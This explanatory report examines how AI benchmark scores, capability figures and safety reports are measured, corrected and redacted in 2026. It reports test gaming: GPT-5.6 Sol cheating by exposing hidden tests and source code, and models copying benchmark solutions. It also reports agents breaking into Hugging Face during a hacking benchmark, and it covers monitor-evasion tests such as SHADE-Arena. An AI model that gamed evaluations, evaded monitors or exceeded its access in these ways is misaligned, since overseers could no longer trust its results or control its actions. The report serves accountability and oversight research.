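In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model often cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment, or using a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness. The time-horizon estimate depended on how METR treated those attempts.

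| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon at 50% success | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

None of these rules is quite right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating, so counting every such attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability. Counting the attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding them removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and the interval then extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

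If time horizons double every four months, the difference between the lowest and highest figures equals about 18 months of progress. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models, but it based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend.

METR could truthfully have published only the 11.3 hours that its usual method gives. Readers would then not have known that another defensible rule gives a number six times as large, and a forecaster extrapolating time horizons would have added 11.3 hours to the chart without looking further.

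### Mistakes in the tests

A score can also be wrong because the benchmark is flawed. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real software projects. A model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the repair works. OpenAI compiled this version in 2024, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. OpenAI later audited the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

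The auditors took 138 problems that OpenAI's older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each one, and another team checked every fault they reported. The auditors found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). The most common fault was a test that required an unstated detail. For example, one problem could be solved in many ways, but its tests accepted only code containing a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentions.

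OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the problems it audited, but that rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because it chose problems that a model had often failed. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the full set, which is a minimum because the auditors didn't examine the other 362. Choosing problems the model had failed also makes it hard to find tests so lax that they pass a bad repair.

If no model could solve the 82 problems legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. But some models had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one drew on the software's release notes. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. Each could reproduce details of some problems or their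 official solutions, which must have been in its training data.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It then audited SWE-bench Pro in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* and withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter examined all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, while engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken.

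By then the pass rate of the leading models had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. At 80.3%, a model passes about 587 tasks. If 200 to 249 tasks are broken, only 482 to 531 are sound, so at least 56 to 105 of the passes came from broken tasks. Lax tests account for some of those passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after catching models copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

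FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI developed and runs, had even more errors. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI warned in a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then checked the flags, and the corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI fixed 135 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

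| Benchmark | Who checked | What they checked | Faulty problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI, with outside engineers | 138 of 500, chosen because o3 often failed them | 82, or 59.4% of those checked |
| SWE-bench Pro | OpenAI, with AI agents and engineers | All 731 by filter, then 286 closely | 200 to 249, or 27% to 34% of all |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI, with AI help and human review | The whole set of 350 | 147, or 42% of all |

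According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, correcting the errors raised scores and left the ranking of the models broadly the same. One would expect this if the errors had mostly marked correct answers wrong. A trend line that joined old scores to new ones would show a jump in June caused by the correction rather than by any change in the models.

All of these checkers had an interest in the results. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified after the leading score had risen only six points in six months. It also paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems, and Epoch AI now discloses both facts beside the scores. Fortune (2025) reported that the funding was not disclosed until OpenAI announced o3, which scored just over 25% on the benchmark when other models scored less than 2%. Outsiders can inspect the faulty coding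 problems, but they have to trust Epoch AI's account of the errors in FrontierMath because most of its problems are private.

### How much of its research Claude leads

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude, its family of models, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Outsiders can't rerun this measurement because it describes work inside the company. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic used internal records, including Slack messages, and a scale from 0 to 5. The scale comes from Epoch AI, which had divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and called the list its "best first attempt".

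At level 3, an AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, where it "leads", it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Level 5 is full autonomy, and Anthropic found no cases of it. Anthropic used its own models to assign the ratings.

The headline figure of 26% depends a good deal on where raters draw the line between levels 3 and 4. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, so at least 64% was at level 3. If different raters moved a tenth of that work up one level, the headline figure would rise to about 32%. They could easily disagree about how to rate work in which an engineer gives a model one general instruction and then corrects it four times.

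A model that rates work by other versions of itself may also be too generous. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists this and the lack of a standard method among the difficulties Anthropic acknowledged. A constant bias would distort the trend less than the level. But if a newer Claude rated the August work, part of the increase could come from the change of rater. Anthropic could test this by having one model re-rate the work from both months.

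News reports have already blurred the definitions. Ghaffary writes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude collaborates with staff on about 90% of their work. Raj explains more fully in *AI is now building AI* that the 90% also includes the work that Claude leads.

The index is probably better evidence than what Anthropic offered before, because it uses work records, which don't depend on anyone's memory or guesses. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on an internal survey about the use of the company's models, and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR objected to the sample size, the wording and the coarse questions, and noted that people answer such surveys inaccurately.

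METR has since spent time inside the company. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded in November that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, though Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. This makes a large rise in automation more believable, but it doesn't confirm the 26%, because that figure is a share of work rather than a speed. If the 26% were a share of working hours and Claude eliminated those hours, the company would do the same work only about 1.35 times as fast.

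Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic thinks other developers could produce the same measure from their own records and have outsiders validate it. Until that happens, the 26% figure is best read as Anthropic's own estimate, more trustworthy in direction than in size.

### Correction, a second version or silence

A publisher who finds that a figure is wrong or misleading can correct it openly, issue a dated second version, or change or delete it without saying so. OpenAI made an open correction when it retracted its advice on SWE-bench Pro. It named the earlier recommendation, explained why it had dropped it and left the earlier post online. Epoch AI used a helpful variant of this approach in May, when it told readers to distrust the scores a month before it had better ones.

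Epoch AI published a dated list of changes with the second edition of FrontierMath, along with a link to the first edition. It also retested some older models so that readers could compare them with new ones. The other older models have no score on the second edition, and some may now be impossible to test because their developers have withdrawn them from sale.

Without version numbers, readers can mistake a change in a benchmark's tests for a decline in the models, even when every published score is correct. At its launch, Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, the same as Sol, according to TNW. Later that month, Artificial Analysis gave Astra 53 and Sol 47 on version 4.3. The firm had changed the tests, and the newer ones separate two models that the older ones ranked as equals.

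OpenAI changed figures in its launch post for Astra without such labels. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post and found that OpenAI had altered five measures within about three hours. Astra's reported hallucination rate, the share of answers in which it makes things up, fell from 4.2% to 2% and later returned to 4.2%. Sol's reported score on a hacking benchmark rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, but the higher score came from an effort setting that customers can't buy. OpenAI gave no notice when it replaced the original numbers, so they disappeared from the post just as if it had removed them.

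The post first gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 87.8% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, then 78%, then 83%. That tier has 41 private problems, so the three scores correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers, and the drop of almost ten points came from only four problems. Astra scored 97.6%, so its lead looked twice as large in the second version as in the first.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points and that it had made fixes so that the figures represented its best estimates. Some edits favoured Anthropic, including higher scores for two of its models on a health benchmark. The ARC-AGI-3 figure also has a plausible innocent explanation. A draft sent to journalists gave 98.6%, which matches the foundation's result at maximum effort, while the published figure is close to the foundation's 99.9% at high effort. OpenAI says in its post that it reports the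 best score at any effort. But readers had to piece this together from a web archive and a table on another organisation's site. They couldn't do the same for the hallucination rate because OpenAI's technical document omitted the number of test items, as two Stanford researchers found.

A dated second version is the best of the three for judging progress, provided that the first stays available and the publisher retests enough older models. An open correction is sufficient for a typing error or a withdrawn recommendation. Silent removal is the worst, because nobody tells readers who saved a wrong number that it was wrong. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI suggested to Forlini that companies should report what changed in the test whenever they revise a score, which OpenAI could have done in a few lines.

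### What a government reviewer could add

Developers, organisations that run benchmarks, an independent evaluator and a journalist revealed these problems. A government looking for faulty coding problems would mostly repeat their work. It could contribute more where outsiders lack access, and where those with access have a stake in the result or need the developer's permission. METR cautions against treating its evaluation of Sol as formal oversight.

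A reviewer with legal powers could ask for every run of a test, including those the developer didn't publish. If repeated runs of a benchmark vary with a standard deviation of two points, the best of ten will be about three points above the model's typical score, and the reviewer would need the full list to see that the developer had picked it. The reviewer could also search the training data for the benchmark's questions, which is more reliable than prompting the model to find out what it has memorized.

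For a figure like Anthropic's 26%, the reviewer could draw 200 pieces of work at random and have people rate them without seeing the company's ratings. If they also rated 26% at level 4, the margin of error would be about six points either way. That would be precise enough to confirm a large change since February, but not to distinguish 26% from 30%. The reviewer would have to draw the sample from the company's complete records, because a developer that chose the 200 items could pick ones that supported its figure.

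The reviewer should publish its result as a separate, dated statement that gives the harness, the effort setting, the number of test items and the rule for counting cheating. It does not need to edit or remove the developer's figure. If the two figures differ, readers can see by how much, and the developer can explain why.

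## What developers leave out, and who checks the redactions

An outside reviewer can check a published score or total, but several leading developers no longer publish their training compute. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the number of parameters, 175 billion, and the training compute, 3.14 × 10^23 operations. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, the company withheld the model's size and design, the hardware, the training compute, the training data and the training method.

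OpenAI gave two reasons for leaving out details, competition and the safety implications of large models, but didn't say which reason applied to which detail. A training method could help another group build a dangerous model. Competition probably explains the missing compute total better than safety does, because competitors would mostly learn from it how much to spend.

The GPT-4 report included a chart showing that OpenAI had predicted the model's performance from much smaller models. The chart gave each model's compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers could see how performance improved with compute but couldn't convert any point into FLOP. Such ratios help researchers who study the trend, but not a regulator whose threshold is a number of operations. They hide the scale only while the total compute of every model on the chart stays private, because anyone who learned one model's total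 could calculate the others.

### Scoring companies on what they disclose

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI companies on how much they disclose about their main models. A company gets one point for each of 100 "indicators" it meets, such as stating the size of its training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025.

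For the 2025 edition, the researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. They asked each company for a report on its practices, but six of the 13, including Anthropic and xAI, didn't prepare one, so the researchers gathered the information themselves. They used AI agents to help search and checked the agents' findings by hand.

Nine indicators concern compute. Six cover the compute, duration, hardware, energy use, carbon emissions and water use of the final training run. The other three cover the compute used for the whole project including experiments, who owns the hardware, and how the company divides its compute among its teams. A company that publishes only the total compute for its final training run therefore gets one point out of nine. Wan and colleagues found that training compute and training data were among the subjects companies were most secretive about.

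Companies disclosed capability figures more readily, but often without enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. None of the 13 adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. Such overlap made the coding benchmark scores discussed earlier unreliable.

The fall from 58 to 40 is a poor measure of how much more secretive companies became. The researchers rewrote many of the indicators, as *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) had said later editions would. They also scored different companies. At least four from the previous edition dropped out, and three of the newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, got low scores. Without those three, the 2025 average would have been about 45.

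The way the researchers collected information can also affect the scores. In 2024 every company submitted a report, and the reports included previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators. A company that disclosed nothing new in 2025 could therefore have lost many points without removing anything from its website.

Some companies that appeared in both editions still fell a long way.

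| Company | Points lost, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 2 |
| Anthropic | 5 |
| Google | 6 |
| OpenAI | 14 |
| Meta | 29 |
| Mistral | 37 |

New indicators could easily explain the first three changes. They are less likely to explain all of Meta's change, since Meta submitted a report in both years. Mistral submitted one only in 2024.

AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, more clearly reduced what it disclosed. In 2024 it reported a training total of 6 × 10^23 operations and energy use of 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours, but it gave neither figure in 2025. The two 2024 figures are consistent with each other. If AI21 had used H100 chips at 40% of their 16-bit peak speed, with each drawing 1.5 kilowatts, the run would have taken about 420,000 chip-hours and 630,000 kilowatt-hours. Readers can't make this check for 2025. The 2024 figures are still public, though, and Wan and colleagues print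 them in a footnote.

IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. But IBM sells mostly to other businesses, which may ask more questions before buying, and it isn't competing to train the most capable model. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

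No 2026 edition seems to have appeared. The Brazilian business magazine Exame (2026) was still reporting the 2025 results on 13 October, and it warned readers to interpret the fall cautiously because the criteria had changed.

### Redaction clauses in the laws

Some legislatures now require developers to publish safety documents but let them remove sensitive passages. The table compares California's SB 53, the first version of New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

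| Rule | What the developer may remove | Must it explain the removal? | Who has the full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law | Yes, as far as the secret allows | The developer, for five years |
| RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | Material affecting public safety, trade secrets, privacy, or information that other laws control | No | The developer, and state officials on request |
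| EU code of practice | Material that would weaken safety or security measures, and sensitive commercial information | No | The developer and the AI Office |

New York's amendments of March 2026 rebuilt the RAISE Act on California's model, and the act's redaction rule now appears to match California's in substance. Illinois's SB 315 also requires publication and permits redactions.

California's rule gives the public the most information about each redaction, because the developer must describe the type of information it removed and its reason for removing it. But the state doesn't automatically receive the removed text. The attorney general, who enforces the law, would presumably have to ask for it during an investigation.

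Under the European code, the public sees a summary that need not mark what the company left out. The AI Office receives the full safety report unless national security law prevents it, so its officials can judge whether a removal was reasonable. Under the California rule, readers can see that something was removed. Neither rule gives anyone the full text and also requires them to report publicly on it.

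These clauses have little effect on the disclosure of training compute totals. SB 53 requires developers to justify their redactions, but it doesn't require them to publish their training compute, so they can leave the number out without explaining why.

Europe's AI Act requires providers to record their training compute and give the figure to the AI Office on request. This lets the regulator check a total that the public can't see. But officials must protect confidential information, so if they found that a widely quoted estimate was wrong by a factor of three, they might not be free to correct it.

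The clauses are also poorly suited to removing a figure after publication. Suppose a developer posts a required report in January and blacks out a paragraph in June, citing trade secrets. The trade secret claim would be weak because publication had already ended the protection. Public safety would be a better reason, unless most interested readers had saved the January version.

### Reviewing a redaction

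Readers who can't see a redacted passage can rely on someone who has read it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) is a detailed example. Anthropic had concluded in a report that the risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6 acting on its own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It removed five passages from the public version and gave METR the full text.

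METR assessed the redactions in four ways.

| What METR considered | What it found |
|---|---|
| Scope | Five passages, each with a footnote giving the reason |
| Stated reasons | Mostly accurate. Four footnotes cited intellectual property and one cited public safety, where METR would have added operational security |
| Balance between the company's interests and the public's | Reasonable in all five cases, though Anthropic could release part of one passage at little cost |
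| Effect on METR's disagreements with the report | The removed information had little influence on METR's conclusions |

One of the four passages labelled as intellectual property did not contain any, although METR accepted that it was commercially sensitive. A reader without access to the redacted text could not have found that mistake. METR (2025) had also found that the redactions in an earlier Anthropic risk report were justified on balance.

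The five redactions are a poor measure of how much the public missed. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions in private, and some of the answers changed its assessment. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training environments for any that might reward the model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed for 4% of them, and that people had then checked those for obvious problems. This made METR less worried, but the risk report contained neither fact.

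Anthropic had reported a high result for Opus 4.6 on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a hidden task during ordinary work without a monitor noticing. In another private answer, Anthropic told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. This slightly reassured METR about the model but made it slightly more inclined to suspect undiscovered errors in Anthropic's other experiments. Readers learned of the doubt about the figure from METR's review rather than from the report itself.

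METR didn't assess whether Anthropic should have published each of its private answers. In a fuller check, the reviewer would ask the developer for the passages it had blacked out and a list of relevant facts it had left out. That would take longer, and the developer could leave items off the list.

METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and explained how its reviews differed. Dated versions are as useful for checking redactions as for checking scores, because readers can see whether a passage disappeared from one version to the next.

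An evaluator can also tell readers what types of material are missing. When a reader asked what METR had removed from an earlier report involving OpenAI, METR's Lucas Sato listed details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from a model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He said none of it had affected METR's conclusions or tone. The list reveals very little, but it lets readers see that METR didn't remove a test score.

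Under a policy it adopted in February 2026, Anthropic publishes a general risk report every three to six months and may leave sensitive material out of the public version. When the policy calls for an outside review, the reviewers receive the report with few or no redactions. But Anthropic has promised only to work towards comprehensive public review of every report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not. METR published reviews of two sections of that report anyway, on 20 October and 5 November.

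### The report on the Hugging Face incident

Evaluators also have to negotiate redactions to their own reports. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigate on its premises for six days. The three investigators received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and took no payment.

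Under the terms described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the investigators were free to describe the general scope and conditions of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Where it did, both sides tried to agree on a description of what was missing. The investigators state at the top of the report that OpenAI did not remove anything important that the text doesn't mention.

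The statement is useful because it covers redactions that readers can't see, but it applies only to information important to the investigators' conclusions. Another researcher might have drawn a different conclusion from information these three considered minor.

Besides making redactions, OpenAI commented on the draft, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the investigators stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. They also admitted that their wish not to discourage developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

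This admission is more worrying than the redactions, because a notice at the top of a report can't show readers which sentence was softened. The investigators deserve credit for disclosing it. They depended on OpenAI for evidence and received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

### The October dispute

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "embedded" evaluators, who would work inside AI companies with access similar to employees'. He said they should be able to publish their main findings without the companies' editorial control. Within days, OpenAI agreed that the evaluators should have editorial independence.

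In an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than a hundred researchers then set out what such evaluators would need. They asked for access equal to that of senior employees, protection from retaliation, and funding that would continue after an unflattering report. They also wanted evaluators to be able to publish their findings and evidence, subject only to a time-limited redaction process that companies could use to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. By the time Reuters wrote about the letter in October, more than 200 people had signed it.

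The letter's grounds for redaction are about as broad as California's, and intellectual property alone could cover a model's total training compute. The signatories differ from the companies mainly over control. They want the evaluator to decide what a report concludes, and they want a review deadline so that a company can't delay publication by continuing to review the report. They would also limit the scope of non-disclosure agreements.

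OpenAI published its own principles on 22 September. They included time for the company to fix problems before an assessor disclosed those problems, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Software companies often ask for this delay when somebody finds a security flaw, with good reason if publication would help an attacker. The delay is harder to justify for a benchmark score or a compute total, which doesn't need fixing.

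Reuters then reported that the private negotiations had gone differently. Two people familiar with them said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications. By 8 October, Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators seemed to have changed.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it didn't seek to approve full reports, but normally redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters had also seen a contract that could prevent an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

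The companies concede quite a lot in their replies. A new firm that needs Anthropic's approval doesn't have the freedom Amodei described. If a contract lets the company define "confidential" broadly, a right to redact confidential information could amount to editorial control over any finding based on internal evidence. The evaluator could still tell readers that OpenAI had made major redactions, but they wouldn't know what the evaluator had found.

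Employees may also hesitate to talk to evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Even if OpenAI is right, the dismissals might discourage an engineer from telling an evaluator that a published score is misleading.

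### Trade secrets

The companies worry that an evaluator could take proprietary information to a competitor. The fear is reasonable because the same few organisations work with several rival companies, and a developer can't take back a training method once a rival has learned it. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

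Thieves could also target the evaluators. METR disclosed on 31 August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An organisation that held training records from several companies would be a more attractive target than any one of those companies.

Some technical details are both commercially valuable and necessary for judging risk. Suppose an evaluator finds that a company's training method teaches its models to hide their mistakes. The public can't fully understand the finding without some description of the method, but that description might help a competitor. A general warning would protect the secret, but outside scientists could do little with it.

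The companies could also refuse to let evaluators in. No law requires OpenAI to admit METR, so evaluators who insist on publishing everything may not get access at all. The Hugging Face investigators reasoned in roughly this way. This is a practical reason to compromise, but only because the companies control access. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes that power imbalance as common across the industry. If governments required companies to admit evaluators, as they require banks to admit examiners, the companies could still ask for redactions but couldn't threaten to shut evaluators out.

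### Public evidence

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three Hugging Face investigators, thinks the public needs the evidence itself as well as an evaluator's verdict. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk about "auditing" AI companies. An auditor compares a claim with a standard, but the companies' claims about losing control of their systems are too vague to verify, and nobody has agreed on the standards. She wants outsiders to produce new evidence first, as scientists do, and to publish as much of it as they can.

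She expects three groups to benefit. Companies would learn from one another's public reports, since antitrust concerns and rivalry make private exchanges difficult. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, could help set standards. Readers could judge the evaluators, because leniency is easier to spot in a full account of the evidence than in a bare verdict.

Cotra accepts that some redaction for intellectual property is unavoidable. In the Hugging Face report, she and her colleagues described their methods but not the exact instructions they gave the AI agents that helped analyse the transcripts. She still thinks a careful reader can interpret the incident about as well as she can. That may be a little optimistic, since most of the transcripts are private and readers can't check them for anything the investigators missed. She also works for METR, which would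 have more influence if companies adopted her approach.

Her argument is strongest for capability figures, because the test conditions readers need to interpret a score reveal little about how to build a model. Companies have a better trade-secret case for training compute, but an evaluator could confirm that a total exceeds 10^26 operations without publishing the exact number. That would show that the company is over California's threshold while revealing very little to competitors.

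A redacted training method is harder to handle. An evaluator can describe the type of information removed, say whether it affected the conclusions, and give the full text to a second evaluator, who could publicly disagree. The open letter asks companies to give several evaluators access and let them report when they disagree.

### The November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they would get access to some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also provides for disputes, conflicts of interest and waiting periods before publication.

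Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised the terms. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, and it chooses which employees Apollo can interview. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so the magazine isn't a neutral critic, but these points come from the companies' own announcements.

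The projects are also short. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on whether OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. Apollo's project lasts four months. Neither is likely to provide continuous supervision. However, METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring during three weeks of testing, and METR published a report on them in October, while the wider dispute continued.

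Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI chose credible partners and deserves credit for acting voluntarily, but he concludes that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. He was more encouraged when OpenAI later released data on its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. An analyst who knows roughly how perplexity falls as training compute rises might be able to estimate from the data some of the compute totals that OpenAI has kept private since GPT-4.

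## How the United States government handled AI evaluation results in 2026

The United States government tests AI models through CAISI, a unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). OpenAI and Anthropic have given CAISI early access to their models, and it used to publish some of its findings. In 2026 the White House took closer control of this work. Officials withheld new results and took down one announcement, but they seem to have left the older test scores online.

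### What CAISI had published

CAISI's best-known reports compared Chinese models with American ones. The first, in September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in NIST's announcement that the report showed that American AI "dominates". A later evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, also measured censorship. CAISI found that the model's answers matched about 26% of Communist Party talking points when the questions were in Chinese and 7% when they were in English.

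On 1 May 2026 CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The table gives some of the scores.

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
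| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Overall rating | Five subjects combined | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

In the overall rating, every 200 points triples the odds that a model solves a given task. If V4 solved a task half the time, Opus 4.6 would solve it about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

In the evaluation, CAISI also reviewed figures that DeepSeek had already published. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. In CAISI's tests, it was level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond and didn't accuse the company of publishing a false number. V4 fell behind mainly on tests that DeepSeek's report had left out. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it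 couldn't pick the ones on which V4 did badly.

The eight-month estimate depends on a few tests. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks and came within two points of it on both science benchmarks. But CAISI weighted five subjects equally and used only one benchmark each for hacking and abstract reasoning, so those two results had a large effect on V4's rating. It also estimated the hacking score from a subset of the tasks. Outsiders can't rerun PortBench, because CAISI built it and keeps the tasks private. Epoch AI's separate seven-month estimate makes the result more believable.

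CAISI's page on V4 was still online on 13 June, after the reported order to stop publishing. NIST's list of AI news included the first DeepSeek evaluation in mid-August and still included the V4 evaluation in mid-November. These pages contain figures that a cautious official might want to withdraw, such as GPT-5.5's 71% on a hacking benchmark. The government produced that score itself, so it would have had a better legal claim to it than to a company's own result. There is no sign that anyone tried to withdraw it.

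### The deleted announcement

On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let CAISI test new models for security flaws before releasing them to the public. By 11 May the announcement page was gone, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's website. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained the removal.

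In June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that White House officials had told CAISI to remove the announcement while they finished an executive order on AI security. If the order was about to give some of the testing to other agencies, an announcement that CAISI would do it could soon have been out of date. A dated note on the page would have solved that problem without leaving readers to wonder what had happened.

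The announcement contained no compute or capability figures, but its removal is the clearest known case in 2026 of the government withdrawing public information about AI testing. The removal hid almost nothing, because the three companies knew what they had agreed to and the deletion led to another news story that repeated the main terms. In August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, was still asking the department to justify the removal (Khanna (2026)).

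### What the June order makes secret

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to set up a system for testing new models.

Under section 3(a), the agencies must develop a "classified benchmarking process" to measure how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. They must also choose the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides this after consulting other officials. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

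Section 3(b) creates a voluntary arrangement in which a developer can ask whether an unfinished model counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose those partners. The public may not get the model until well after this first limited release.

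Section 3(c) rules out using this part of the order to create a compulsory licence or other mandatory clearance for developing, publishing or releasing new models. Because the wording protects only models, a company couldn't rely on it if an official objected to a benchmark score on its website, but nothing in the order gives the official the power to remove the score.

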